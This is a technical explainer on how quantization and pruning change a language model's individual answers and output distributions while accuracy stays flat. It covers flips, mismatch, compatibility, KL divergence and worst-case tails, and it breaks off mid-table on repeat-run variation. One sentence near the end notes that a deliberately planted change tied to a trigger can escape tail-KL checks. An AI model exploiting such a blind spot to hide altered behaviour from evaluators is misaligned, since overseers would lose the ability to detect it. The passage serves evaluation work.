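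Quantization can affect performance much more on some agent benchmarks than on others. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study of twelve agentic tasks in which Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization reduced performance by 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool use, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that quantized coding agents can keep their final accuracy while changing how they reach a solution, which tools they use and how they fail.

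### When it matters which answers are wrong

The staff forwarding emails don't need to know which 200 went to the wrong place, but a hospital would need to know if the 60 questions the modified model newly got wrong were about emergencies and the 60 it newly got right were about vitamins. Twagirayezu and Mitra found a possible case of this in a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 3% lower than the original on HealthBench as a whole but 27% lower on the conversations that called for an emergency referral. There were only 19 of those conversations, and the researchers treat the result as a reason for further testing.

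Which errors a model makes can also matter because people learn where to expect them. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about these patients, even though the software is more accurate overall.

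They tested the idea with paid participants who played a game of 150 rounds. In each round an AI system labelled an object as defective or not. A participant who accepted the label won 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or could have the correct answer worked out for no gain or loss. The system was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average:

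0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents

Participants could make money only by learning which kinds of object the system got wrong. After 75 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Participants did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they did worse than they would have with the old system, because what they had learned no longer held. Their performance levelled off again as they learned the new pattern of errors, so some of the harm may be temporary. The harm was also larger because the researchers set a heavy penalty for wrong answers, to imitate high-stakes work.

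In this experiment the test and the task were identical and accuracy went up, so a benchmark that closely matches the model's use is not enough when people check only some of its answers. The same should hold for software built around a model's known mistakes, such as a filter that sends certain kinds of question to a person.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score for such cases, the share of the original's correct answers that the modified model also gets right:

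compatibility score = d/(b + d)

In the 1,000-question example, the compatibility score is 740/800, or 92.5%. Ordinary retraining can push it much lower. The researchers retrained a simple model that predicts hospital deaths, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. Its predictions improved overall, but its compatibility score was only 40%.

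## Prediction mismatch

Prediction mismatch is the share of inputs on which the original and the modified model give different answers. It is 15% in the 1,000-question example, although both models score 80%. Changes can't cancel out in this measure, because every changed answer adds to the count, whether or not the new answer is correct.

### Variants of the measure

Let *w* be the number of questions on which both models are wrong but give different answers, 30 in the example. Then

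mismatch = (b + c + w)/N

Several related measures use the same four groups of questions. They are easy to confuse, and they give very different numbers for the same pair of models.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | (b + c)/N | 12% |
| Prediction mismatch | (b + c + w)/N | 15% |
| Correctness agreement: both models right | d/N | 74% |
| Compatibility score: original's right answers kept | d/(b + d) | 92.5% |
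| Error compatibility: modified model's errors that the original also made | a/(a + b) | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa, for right and wrong | see below | 0.625 |

Of the three measures, only prediction mismatch can be computed without the correct answers. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) added error compatibility because the compatibility score is not very informative when the modified model is very accurate. Suppose the original answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the modified model 990, and the original had answered correctly the ten that the modified model gets wrong. The modified model keeps 890 of the original's 900 correct answers, so the compatibility score is 98.9%. The error compatibility is zero, because the original made none of the modified model's ten errors.

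Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and Pₑ is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example, Pₒ is 0.88 and Pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa depends heavily on how hard the test is, so it is a poor way to compare results from different tests. If 5% of answers flip and the accuracies are equal, kappa is 0.90 when both models score 60% but 0.47 when both score 95%.

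In running text, each position can count as one input. Under teacher forcing, both models read the same fixed text, and the next-token mismatch is the share of positions at which their most probable next tokens differ. Felicio mostly used text that the original model had generated by greedy decoding. The original's top choice is then always the next token in the text, so the mismatch is the share of tokens that the modified model would have chosen differently.

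Names vary between papers. Felicio calls a changed next token a flip. Dutta and colleagues use "flips" for changes in correctness and "all flips" for the full mismatch. Two published flip rates are not directly comparable if only one includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

### How the measures limit one another

The accuracy change, ignoring its sign, can't exceed the flips, and the flips can't exceed the mismatch:

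|c − b| ≤ b + c ≤ b + c + w

The first two are equal only if all the flips go in the same direction. The second and third are equal if *w* is zero, which is always true on a test with two options because each question has only one wrong answer.

The two accuracies also set an upper limit. When two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. The questions with different answers therefore can't outnumber the original's errors plus the modified model's errors:

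mismatch ≤ (1 − A₀) + (1 − A₁) = 2 − A₀ − A₁

If the original and modified models both score 90%, their predictions can differ on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the questions. The mismatch reaches 20% if they never get the same question wrong. If both score 80%, the limit is 40%, and at 50% or below there is no useful limit.

This argument fails when a question has several correct answers. Two models could each write a working program for every task in a test, but write different programs each time. Both would have 100% accuracy, but comparing their text would give a mismatch of 100%. For open-ended tasks, evaluators usually compare extracted final answers or grades instead.

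### From churn to compressed language models

The idea is older than large language models. In 2016, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, a paper mostly from Google, looked at classifiers that engineers retrain repeatedly with new data. Ideally, every prediction that changes between versions would be an improvement. In practice many changes are gains and losses that cancel, which they called unnecessary churn. For flips, the part that cancels is

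flips − |accuracy change| = 2 × (the smaller of b and c)/N

or 12% in the example, where the flips bring no gain at all. *Launch and Iterate* describes a way of training the new classifier to stay close to the old one, which reduced churn without hurting accuracy.

Later work found churn even when the training data stayed the same. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared five image classifiers from separate training runs. All were about 76% accurate, but their predictions on individual images varied a lot. Srivastava and colleagues retrained a very simple model of credit risk on identical data with a new random seed. Accuracy averaged 70.5%, but the second version kept only 94.5% of the first one's correct predictions. Felicio reports that in 2021 Xu and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to compressed copies of BERT, an earlier language model, and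 called it label loyalty.

Dutta and colleagues studied prediction mismatch in large language models in 2024. Their main comparison covered five Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They quantized most of these in six ways and ran seven tests, including MMLU, science questions and tests of common sense. They used greedy decoding and scored the options directly to avoid random variation due to sampling. Later experiments added Llama 3 and Qwen2 models.

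Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original's in most cases, but five of the six methods changed the correctness of many individual answers. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, where the original scored 47.2%:

| Quantization method | Accuracy change (points) | Flips | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | +0.08 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.2% | 6.4% |
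| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −0.62 | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −0.58 | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.6% | 20.9% |

The 13.6% flip rate is the highest in the main comparison, but accuracy also fell by slightly more than 2 points. The AWQ row is a better example of hidden change, because accuracy fell by 0.6 points while one answer in eight changed. The number of bits alone does not reliably predict the flip rate. SmoothQuant and the 8-bit bitsandbytes method, which round activations as well as weights, changed far more answers than 8-bit GPTQ, which rounds only weights.

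Flips were more common on harder tests and with smaller models. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, the five chat models flipped 5.7% to 10.9% of answers on MMLU, but 3.8% to 6.7% on PIQA, an easier test about everyday physical tasks. With AWQ, the flip rate on MMLU was 12.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, 8.2% for the 7-billion version and 2.4% for the 72-billion version.

Other ways of shrinking a model had the same effect. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last few layers of a 13-billion-parameter model, or pruned its weights, accuracy at first barely changed while flips increased steadily.

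### Why gains nearly match losses

Damage to a model corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. This seems odd because, on a four-option test, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. If the original model is right more than half the time, there are also more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance using the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Compression moves the probabilities by a similar amount on most questions, so the answers that change are mainly those with a small margin, which are also the most likely to be wrong. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average margin on MMLU was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones.

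The published figures for the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of that model show how the balance comes about. The original scored 63.2%. Compression changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. As shares of all questions:

- right answers lost: about 3.2%
- wrong answers changed: about 4.9%, of which 2.4% became right and 2.4% became a different wrong answer

The accuracy change is 2.4 − 3.2 = −0.8 points. If right and wrong answers had both changed at the 5.0% rate, and the changed wrong answers had been spread randomly over the other three options, the gains would have been only 0.6%, and accuracy would have fallen by about 2.6 points. The actual drop was smaller because wrong answers changed more often than right ones, and about half of those that changed became right, rather than the third expected by chance. When a model is wrong by a small margin, the right answer is often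 its second choice.

The newly right answers are therefore poor evidence that compression improved anything. In a separate experiment that supports this, Dutta and colleagues added random Gaussian noise, which can't teach a model anything, to the weights of Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 49.4% to 49.0%, while 8.2% of the answers flipped. Accuracy on a set of science questions went from 53.2% to 53.5%, while 6.1% of the answers flipped.

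They chose the amount of noise freely, so their result shows that noise can produce the pattern, but not that quantization behaves like noise of the same size. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and Allan Kevin T (2026) added random noise to Qwen3 0.6B that was as large on average as the error from rounding its weights to 4 bits. Five noisy copies disagreed with an 8-bit copy on 45% to 68% of questions, and the rounded copy disagreed with it on 51%. Felicio found a similar symmetry in next-token predictions. Where the top two tokens were close, compression narrowed the margin between them about as often as it widened it.

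An evaluator can partly predict which answers will change by looking only at the original model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 84% of MMLU answers stayed the same under all six methods, and the original's average margin on those questions was 0.73. The average margin was 0.23 where one method changed the answer, 0.14 where two did, and 0.06 where four or five did. About half of the answers that changed did so under two or more methods.

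### Do flips predict worse writing?

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips on a multiple-choice test predict the quality of free-form answers better than accuracy does. They compared MMLU results with scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades written replies. The rank correlation with the MT-Bench score was −0.75 for flips and 0.36 for accuracy.

The two numbers are suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than they imply. Pooling different models can produce a correlation by itself, because large models tend to have fewer flips and also write better. The published scores can be used to calculate the correlation within each model instead. Across the six compressed copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rank correlation between flips and MT-Bench score is −0.66, and across five copies of the 34-billion-parameter Yi it is −0.60. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 it is +0.54, so the copies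 with more flips tended to score higher. Five or six copies are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from chance, and GPT-4's grading adds noise. The researchers claim a good correlation only for the larger and more capable models.

### Measurements from 2026

The 307,900 decisions in *Chinese Decision* are the largest sample of the studies here. Each one asks the model to choose among lettered options. These are the results for the 8-bit copies:

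| Model size | Accuracy change (points) | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | +0.018 | 1,185 | 1,240 | 98.92% |
| 2 billion | −0.001 | 1,105 | 1,101 | 99.00% |
| 4 billion | +0.018 | 948 | 1,002 | 99.19% |

The gains and losses were nearly equal again, and the mismatch was about 1%. It was higher, around 3%, on rating questions, where neighbouring levels often had similar probabilities. Before quantization, merging each model's adapter into its main weights had already changed 0.45% to 0.68% of the top answers, although people usually regard merging as only a change of file format.

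Not all 8-bit copies match their originals 99% of the time. Khan and Allan Kevin T tested Qwen3 0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions and found that the 8-bit copy changed 5.0% of the answers, while accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.5%. This higher mismatch is probably due mostly to smaller margins. The models in *Chinese Decision* had trained on millions of similar decisions and got about 85% right, whereas Qwen3 0.6B was guessing on many questions. The two studies also used different rounding methods.

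Khan and Allan Kevin T found larger mismatches at 6 bits, though scores were equally stable. The 6-bit copy of Qwen3 1.7B scored 67.6% and the 8-bit copy 67.5%, but they gave different answers to 9.8% of the questions. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the scores were 49.8% and 49.5%, and the mismatch was 15.8%. These are very small models with the simplest kind of rounding, so larger models and better methods should have smaller mismatches, as the Qwen2 results suggest.

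### Long answers

A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so a change to it affects no later tokens. In longer outputs, the two models continue different texts after the first changed token.

Under greedy decoding, if the evaluator feeds the modified model the original's output and finds no next-token mismatches, the modified model would have generated the same text on its own. Otherwise, the two outputs diverge at the first mismatch. Beyond that point, the comparison still uses the original's text, so it doesn't directly show what the modified model would write.

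Even a small mismatch per token makes identical long outputs unlikely. Suppose the models disagree on 1% of tokens, independently at each position. The chance of an identical output is 0.99 to the power of its length:

- 100 tokens: 37%
- 500 tokens: 0.7%

Felicio observed that real disagreements cluster in certain places, so more outputs should be unchanged than this calculation suggests. But when answers run to several paragraphs, comparing whole texts will usually reveal a difference without showing much about its importance. Many of the differences are a choice between two equally good words. Partly for this reason, Dutta and colleagues left changes between wrong answers out of their main measure. They expected exact matches to be so rare on open-ended tasks that including these changes would inflate the count.

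Comparing only the final answers avoids this, but flips are still much more common when the model has to reason its way to an answer. An 8-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, without chat training, gave these results:

| Test | What the model writes | Accuracy change (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | One letter | +0.1 | 1.7% |
| TriviaQA | A short factual answer | −0.2 | 2.1% |
| GSM8K | A worked solution | −0.3 | 14.3% |

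Someone who measured 1.7% on MMLU might reasonably have called the copy almost identical, even though one in seven mathematics answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

One GSM8K problem shows how this happens. Janet spends $500 on material for a brooch and $800 to have a jeweller make it, then pays 10% of the total for insurance. Llama 3 8B added the costs to get $1,300, took 10% of that, and answered $1,430. Its 4-bit copy took 10% of only the $800, carried that mistake through the remaining steps, and answered $1,380.

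Sometimes the copy never reaches an answer. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B occasionally got stuck repeating the question. Because of this and similar failures, the original gave no valid answer on 2.0% of problems, the 8-bit copy on 2.4% and the 4-bit copy on 3.7%.

Problem difficulty seems to play a similar role in long solutions, where the margin at a single token doesn't explain changes. Dutta and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with its 4-bit copy on competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and found that flips were concentrated among problems near the limit of what the model could do. The average difficulty was 2.49 for problems that both models solved, 2.98 for those that only one solved, and 3.56 for those that neither solved.

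For long outputs, the evaluator needs both next-token mismatch and final-answer mismatch. Next-token mismatch, measured on the original model's text, is how often the modification changes the predicted next token. Final-answer mismatch is how often the two models reach different answers when each generates freely, so it includes the effects of changed tokens on the rest of the output.

### Correctness agreement is not the opposite of flips

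Correctness agreement, which Rababah and colleagues proposed in July 2026, counts only the questions that both models get right. Subtracting it from 100% does not give the share of changed answers, because the remainder also includes every question that both models get wrong. For example, two identical models with 71% accuracy have a correctness agreement of 71%, so the subtraction would give a flip rate of 29% even though no answers changed.

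Rababah and colleagues make this mistake themselves. Their highest agreement score was 0.682, for a 6-bit copy of Mistral 7B on science questions, and they write that it implies a flip rate of 31.8%. The correct formula uses both accuracies:

flips = A₀ + A₁ − 2 × correctness agreement

The reported accuracies are 80.8% for the original and 71.0% for the copy, and both models are right on 68.2% of examples. Exactly one model is therefore right on 15.4% of examples (0.808 + 0.710 − 2 × 0.682 = 0.154). The share that both get right couldn't have exceeded the copy's accuracy of 71.0%. The original was also right on 96% of the examples the copy got right.

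Even 15.4% is uncertain, because the published figures are inconsistent. The reported kappa for the same copy is 0.760, which with these accuracies implies a flip rate of about 8.9%, but accuracy fell by 9.8 points, so the flip rate must be at least 9.8%. The baseline also looks strange. The 8-bit copy of Mistral scored 10 points below the original on these questions, and its perplexity on WikiText-2 was 26% higher, whereas llama.cpp's developers measured an increase of 0.04% for an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B. The most likely explanation is that the original and the copies ran under different settings, in which case some of the disagreement would come from the setup and not from quantization.

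Their general point, that a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same, doesn't depend on these figures. But a correctness agreement score means little unless both models' accuracies are reported with it.

### Does a mismatch matter?

One objection to using prediction mismatch is that a different answer isn't necessarily worse. If the original model scored B slightly above C and the modified model scores C slightly above B, the user has lost almost nothing.

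Felicio reports two ways of pruning the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that changed nearly the same share of next tokens on GSM8K and moved the model's probabilities by the same average amount. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other method, Wanda, raised it by 4.8 points. An evaluator who looked only at mismatch would have rated the two copies about equal, so mismatch can't replace accuracy. In fine-tuning, where the aim is to change some answers, a low mismatch may just mean that the training failed.

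The objection is weaker where other software depends on the exact answers. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them. Under greedy decoding, the larger model accepts a drafted token only if it would have produced the same one, so each mismatch wastes work even if the rejected token was a good one.

Srivastava and colleagues describe a less obvious dependence. A finance department uses text-recognition software to read receipts and keeps a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle llc.", spelled with zeros. An update makes the software more accurate overall but more likely to read a zero as the letter o. The fake name is now read as "Google llc.", which isn't on the list, so the receipt passes. The department could not have detected this problem from the software's accuracy.

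There is a more general reason to measure mismatch. Suppose an evaluator gives each answer a score of 0 or 1 by any fixed rule, such as whether it is correct, whether it refuses the request or whether it favours one political party. The average score can change only through inputs on which the answers differ, and each of those can move the total by at most one. So for every such rule,

change in average score ≤ mismatch

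If the mismatch is 1%, none of these averages can have moved by more than 1 percentage point on the tested inputs, even for properties that nobody thought to check. An accuracy change of zero places no such limit on the averages other than accuracy. The mismatch limit does not extend to other inputs, and if the evaluator compared only final answers, it does not cover the reasoning or wording that led to them.

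A large mismatch doesn't show that any particular property has changed, but any change in behaviour that appears in the answers must be among the mismatched pairs. In the 1,000-question example, the evaluator therefore has 150 pairs of answers to read instead of 1,000.

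## Differences between whole output distributions

Prediction mismatch depends only on each model's top choice. Under greedy decoding, the other probabilities don't affect the output. But Helcig and colleagues point out that most open-weight models come with recommended settings for random sampling, which sometimes produces less probable tokens. If a modification raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the token appears three times in ten instead of once, even though another token is still the most probable. An evaluator can detect such shifts by using teacher forcing and comparing the probabilities the two models give to every possible next token at each position.

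### KL divergence, total variation and overlap

With p(x) again the original's probability for token x and q(x) the modified model's, the KL divergence at one position is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x))

It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the modified model gives zero probability to a token that the original could produce.

Because the original's probabilities weight the sum, the direction of a change matters. Suppose a modification cuts a token's probability from 1% to one in a million, and one other token absorbs the difference. The KL divergence is 0.082 nats. If the probability instead rises from one in a million to 1%, it is only 0.010 nats. The divergence is therefore larger when a model stops producing something than when it starts producing something new. An evaluator worried about new outputs can also compute KL(q, p), which swaps the two figures.

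Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance is the share of the probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on which model comes first. It also equals the largest change in the probability of any group of tokens. If the distance is 0.05 at the first token of a reply, the chance that the reply opens with a token that usually begins a refusal has changed by at most 5 percentage points.

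The probability that has not moved is the overlap:

overlap = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV(p, q)

Helcig and colleagues average the overlap across positions and call the result the expected acceptance rate. The name comes from speculative decoding with random sampling, where the overlap is the chance that the larger model accepts a token drafted by the smaller one.

The overlap is also the highest rate at which two samplers, one for each model, can be made to agree. Suppose the original gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the modified model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. With the best possible coordination of their random draws, the two samplers pick the same token 90% of the time, and otherwise the original picks A while the modified model picks B. With independent draws they agree only 36% of the time, and two independent draws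 from the original agree only 38% of the time. So even if the expected acceptance rate is 0.99, users who put the same question to both models may see the same token less than 99% of the time.

Pinsker's inequality connects KL divergence to total variation:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p, q)/2)

Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence, which is hard to interpret by itself, into a limit on how much any probability can have changed. If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, no token or group of tokens can have gained or lost more than 10 percentage points of probability. The inequality also holds for averages over many positions.

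The upper limit that KL divergence sets on total variation is often much higher than the actual total variation. For a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, Helcig and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.028 nats, which allows a total variation of up to 0.118. They measured an overlap of 0.938, so the actual total variation was about 0.062. A small total variation places no limit on the KL divergence, which can be very large if the modified model gives a rare token a probability very close to zero.

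### Two cases that separate distance from mismatch

In these invented cases, each model chooses between two answers.

| | Near tie | Confident original |
|---|---|---|
| Original's probabilities | 0.501, 0.499 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| Modified model's probabilities | 0.499, 0.501 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.000008 | 0.46 |
| Total variation | 0.002 | 0.39 |
| Overlap | 0.998 | 0.61 |
| Top answer | Changes | Stays the same |

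The near tie counts as a mismatch, but a user who samples from the models would need thousands of samples to notice a difference. In the other case there is no mismatch, but the second answer now appears in 40 of 100 samples instead of 1. If that answer is wrong, the modified model makes 40 times as many errors on this question, and a test with greedy decoding detects none of these errors.

The top margin, the gap between the original's two highest probabilities, explains both results. The top answer can change only if this gap closes, and neither probability can move by more than the total variation. The answer can therefore change only if the margin is at most twice the total variation. In the near tie, the margin is 0.002, so a tiny shift is enough. For the confident original, the margin is 0.98 and twice the total variation is only 0.78, so the top answer cannot change.

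Similar cases occur in real models. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared five small models with quantized copies on four benchmarks. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, a 2-bit copy of Gemma 2B gave the same answer as the original every time, although the average total variation between their output distributions was 0.27. Both models answered "true" to every question, so their accuracy of 62.2% was the share of questions whose correct answer was "true".

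Mistral 7B showed the opposite pattern on questions about cause and effect. A 4-bit copy flipped 78% of the answers with an average total variation of only 0.03. The published scores imply that the original answered "yes" to about a fifth of the questions and the copy to nearly all of them. Accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 48.9% because about half the correct answers were "yes".

Neither example is as simple as the invented ones, because Qamar and colleagues measured the distance on the first token after the prompt but chose each answer by scoring the full text of the options. The distances and the answers therefore don't come from exactly the same probabilities. They also prove that grouping tokens into answers cannot increase the total variation. So if the next token alone decides the answer, a small distance over the whole vocabulary guarantees a small distance between the answer probabilities.

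### How closely the measures agree

Quantized models with larger shifts in probability usually change more answers. Across many combinations of model and quantization method, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and flips on MMLU. Like their MT-Bench correlations, this figure pools models of different sizes.

Nikolić and colleagues avoided this by comparing copies of the same model. They measured KL divergence on Wikipedia text and counted flips on benchmarks for coding, mathematics and other tasks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 across all the Qwen3.6 copies and 0.92 across all the Devstral copies. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlation stayed almost as high for Qwen3.6 but fell to 0.55 for Devstral. KL divergence on ordinary text is therefore a good guide to how many answers will change, but it is less reliable when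 all the copies are close to the original.

KL divergence is a poor guide to whether individual answers are correct. On a set of programming problems, Nikolić and colleagues found that a copy's typical KL divergence was only 8% to 22% higher on the problems it failed than on those it solved. For problems that only one of two copies had solved, they also guessed that the copy with the lower KL divergence was the successful one. The guess was right 42% to 49% of the time, no better than chance. They suggest that this is because many different programs can solve the same problem, so a copy can depart from the original's wording without making an error.

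A low average KL divergence is better evidence about overall performance. Helcig and colleagues added random noise to the weights of six models and found that benchmark accuracy held steady while the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. Mathematics and programming were among the tasks more sensitive to the noise. The result supports using KL divergence to check for the kind of diffuse damage that rounding causes.

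Different distance measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same models. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same expected acceptance rate, 0.967 for one with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit layers and 0.964 for a uniform 5-bit copy. But the mixed copy's KL divergence was nearly three times as high, at 0.0196 nats compared with 0.0068. One likely reason is that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a shift, while total variation grows in proportion to it, so a few badly affected positions can raise the average KL divergence a lot.

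### Preserving scores and preserving the distribution

Helcig and colleagues distinguish two standards for a compressed model. The model preserves scores if it keeps at least 99% of the original's average score over a set of benchmarks, with random sampling and three runs of each test. It preserves the distribution if its expected acceptance rate is about 0.99 or higher, although they relaxed this target to as low as 0.985 for some models.

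They then looked for the smallest copy that met each standard. Each group of layers could have its own precision, from 2 to 8 bits, and the groups whose rounding changed the output most received more bits.

| Model | Bits per weight to preserve scores | Bits per weight to preserve the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
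| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.59 | 6.55 |

Llama 3.3 70B needed more than the 5 to 6 bits given in the researchers' summary. The figures for Qwen3.5 27B leave out the layers kept at 16 bits, so they understate its size. Among the other models, the lowest figure that preserved the score is 3.59 bits.

Other people's 4-bit copies of Llama 3.3 70B met the looser of the two standards but not the stricter one. Two of the copies were made with advanced methods. The QTIP copy kept 99.9% of the original's average score but had an expected acceptance rate of only 0.954, and the YAQA copy kept 99.5% with a rate of only 0.962.

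Preserving the whole output distribution, rather than only the score, had a small practical benefit for Qwen3 8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. On school mathematics problems, the score-preserving copy was slightly more accurate than the original, but its reasoning was 2.2% longer on average. The distribution-preserving copy's reasoning was the same length as the original's. Length varied by about 19% between runs of the same problem, so an operator who pays for each token would notice the extra length only across many requests.

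Even the distribution-preserving copy sometimes chose a different top token from the original. When Helcig and colleagues fed it 6,531 tokens of the original's greedy output, its next-token choice differed 1.9% of the time, which they describe as minor differences in style. Most of these mismatches were probably near ties. In similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between the competing tokens at a mismatch was 0.148 for a uniform 4-bit copy and 0.020 for a distribution-preserving one.

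Such a copy's output is practically indistinguishable from the original's, as they describe it, only over short stretches of text. Per-token KL divergences add up over a text that the original generates. The distribution-preserving copy of Qwen3 8B averaged 0.0023 nats per token, so a 1,000-token response would accumulate 2.3 nats at that rate. Someone who could compute both models' probabilities for the response would typically find it about ten times as probable under the original as under the copy, since e^2.3 is about 10.

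### What the mean hides

A single KL figure for a copy is normally the mean over all positions in the test text. *DPA-MoE* (2026), which describes a way to adjust a model's precision while it runs, uses this mean as its main measure of fidelity and reports reductions in it of up to 4.5 times. A lower mean does not show that KL fell at the worst positions.

Unsloth publishes quantized models, and its *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) includes the figures needed to check this. The figures are for four of its quantized copies of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. One position in a thousand has a value above the 99.9th percentile.

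| Nominal precision | File size | Mean KL (nats) | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 12.0 GB | 0.0970 | 2.91 | 8.24 |
| 3-bit | 16.1 GB | 0.0308 | 0.95 | 5.51 |
| 4-bit | 19.2 GB | 0.0137 | 0.41 | 5.89 |
| 5-bit | 23.2 GB | 0.0069 | 0.24 | 5.54 |

The mean KL divergence was more than three quarters lower for the 5-bit copy than for the 3-bit copy, but the maximum was almost the same. In the 4-bit copy, one position in a thousand had a KL divergence above 0.41 nats, close to the 0.46 for the confident original in the invented case. The maximum of 5.89 is far more serious. If the original was almost certain of one token at that position, the copy gave that token a probability of about 0.3%.

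In March 2026, Unsloth changed its quantization method to reduce the maximum. The new 4-bit copy's maximum was 2.88 nats, about half the old copy's, and its file was 8% larger.

People who publish quantized models commonly report the tail. Unsloth describes the 99.9th percentile as the figure generally used and recommends the maximum for finding extreme outliers. llama.cpp prints the mean, the median, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, and the maximum. The tail can be small after a harmless conversion. When llama.cpp's developers compared two 16-bit versions of Llama 3 8B, the mean was 0.000025 nats and the maximum was 0.012.

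The tail figures also have weaknesses. The 99.9th percentile doesn't reflect how bad the worst position in a thousand is, and the maximum depends on a single position and tends to rise as the test text gets longer. They also don't solve the problem of choosing between good copies. Nikolić and colleagues found that neither the median nor the 90th or 99th percentile predicted benchmark scores among the copies closest to the original.

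Their main use is to show the evaluator where to look. Someone who finds a maximum of 5.89 can read the passage where it occurred and judge whether the copy lost an interchangeable word or the name of a drug. This works only for passages in the test text, so a deliberate change that needs a particular trigger can leave the maximum low as well if the test text doesn't contain that trigger.

### Access and storage

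Both models must use the same vocabulary, and the evaluator needs their probabilities at every position. Someone who can run both models can get these easily, but many hosted services return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens, so their users can't calculate the full distances.

Saving whole output distributions also takes a lot of disk space. llama.cpp saves the original model's outputs, then compares each modified copy with them. For Llama 3 on the WikiText-2 test set, the saved file takes 37 GiB. The program rounds the saved values to limit the file's size. When its developers compared the original with its own saved outputs, they measured a KL divergence of 0.00055 nats, which they attribute to the rounding. The 8-bit copy had a divergence of 0.0014 nats.

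Nikolić and colleagues calculate that storing the full distribution for a million tokens of Qwen3.6's output would take about 500 GB, because its vocabulary has 248,320 tokens. Keeping only the 60 most probable tokens at each position reduces this to less than half a gigabyte, but it requires an arbitrary rule for missing tokens. If one of the original's top 60 tokens is not in the copy's top 60, Nikolić and colleagues assign it a fixed probability of about 0.00005, whatever its real value.

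When a service returns only text, an evaluator can ask each model the same question many times and compare how often each answer appears. A hundred samples from each model would easily reveal a change in an answer's frequency from 1% to 40%. For an answer that appears about half the time, the standard error in each model's frequency would be 5 percentage points, and reducing it to half a point would take 10,000 samples. An evaluator can feasibly estimate total variation between short answers this way. KL divergence is harder to estimate, because an answer that the original gave once and the modified model never gave would make the estimate infinite.

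## Differences that the modification did not cause

Even an unmodified model can answer some questions differently when it runs again or on other hardware. The share of answers that change is the repeat-run mismatch, and an evaluator needs it to interpret a mismatch between two models. If a modified copy answers 3% of questions differently from the original, but the original also differs from itself on 3% between runs, the modification may not have caused the difference.

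Kübler and colleagues ran an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions, then ran it again in four ways that should make no difference. They also tested quantized copies on the same questions.

| Compared with the first run of the original | Flips |
|---|---|
| Same model, same command | 1.3% |
| Same model, one GPU instead of eight | 2.4% |
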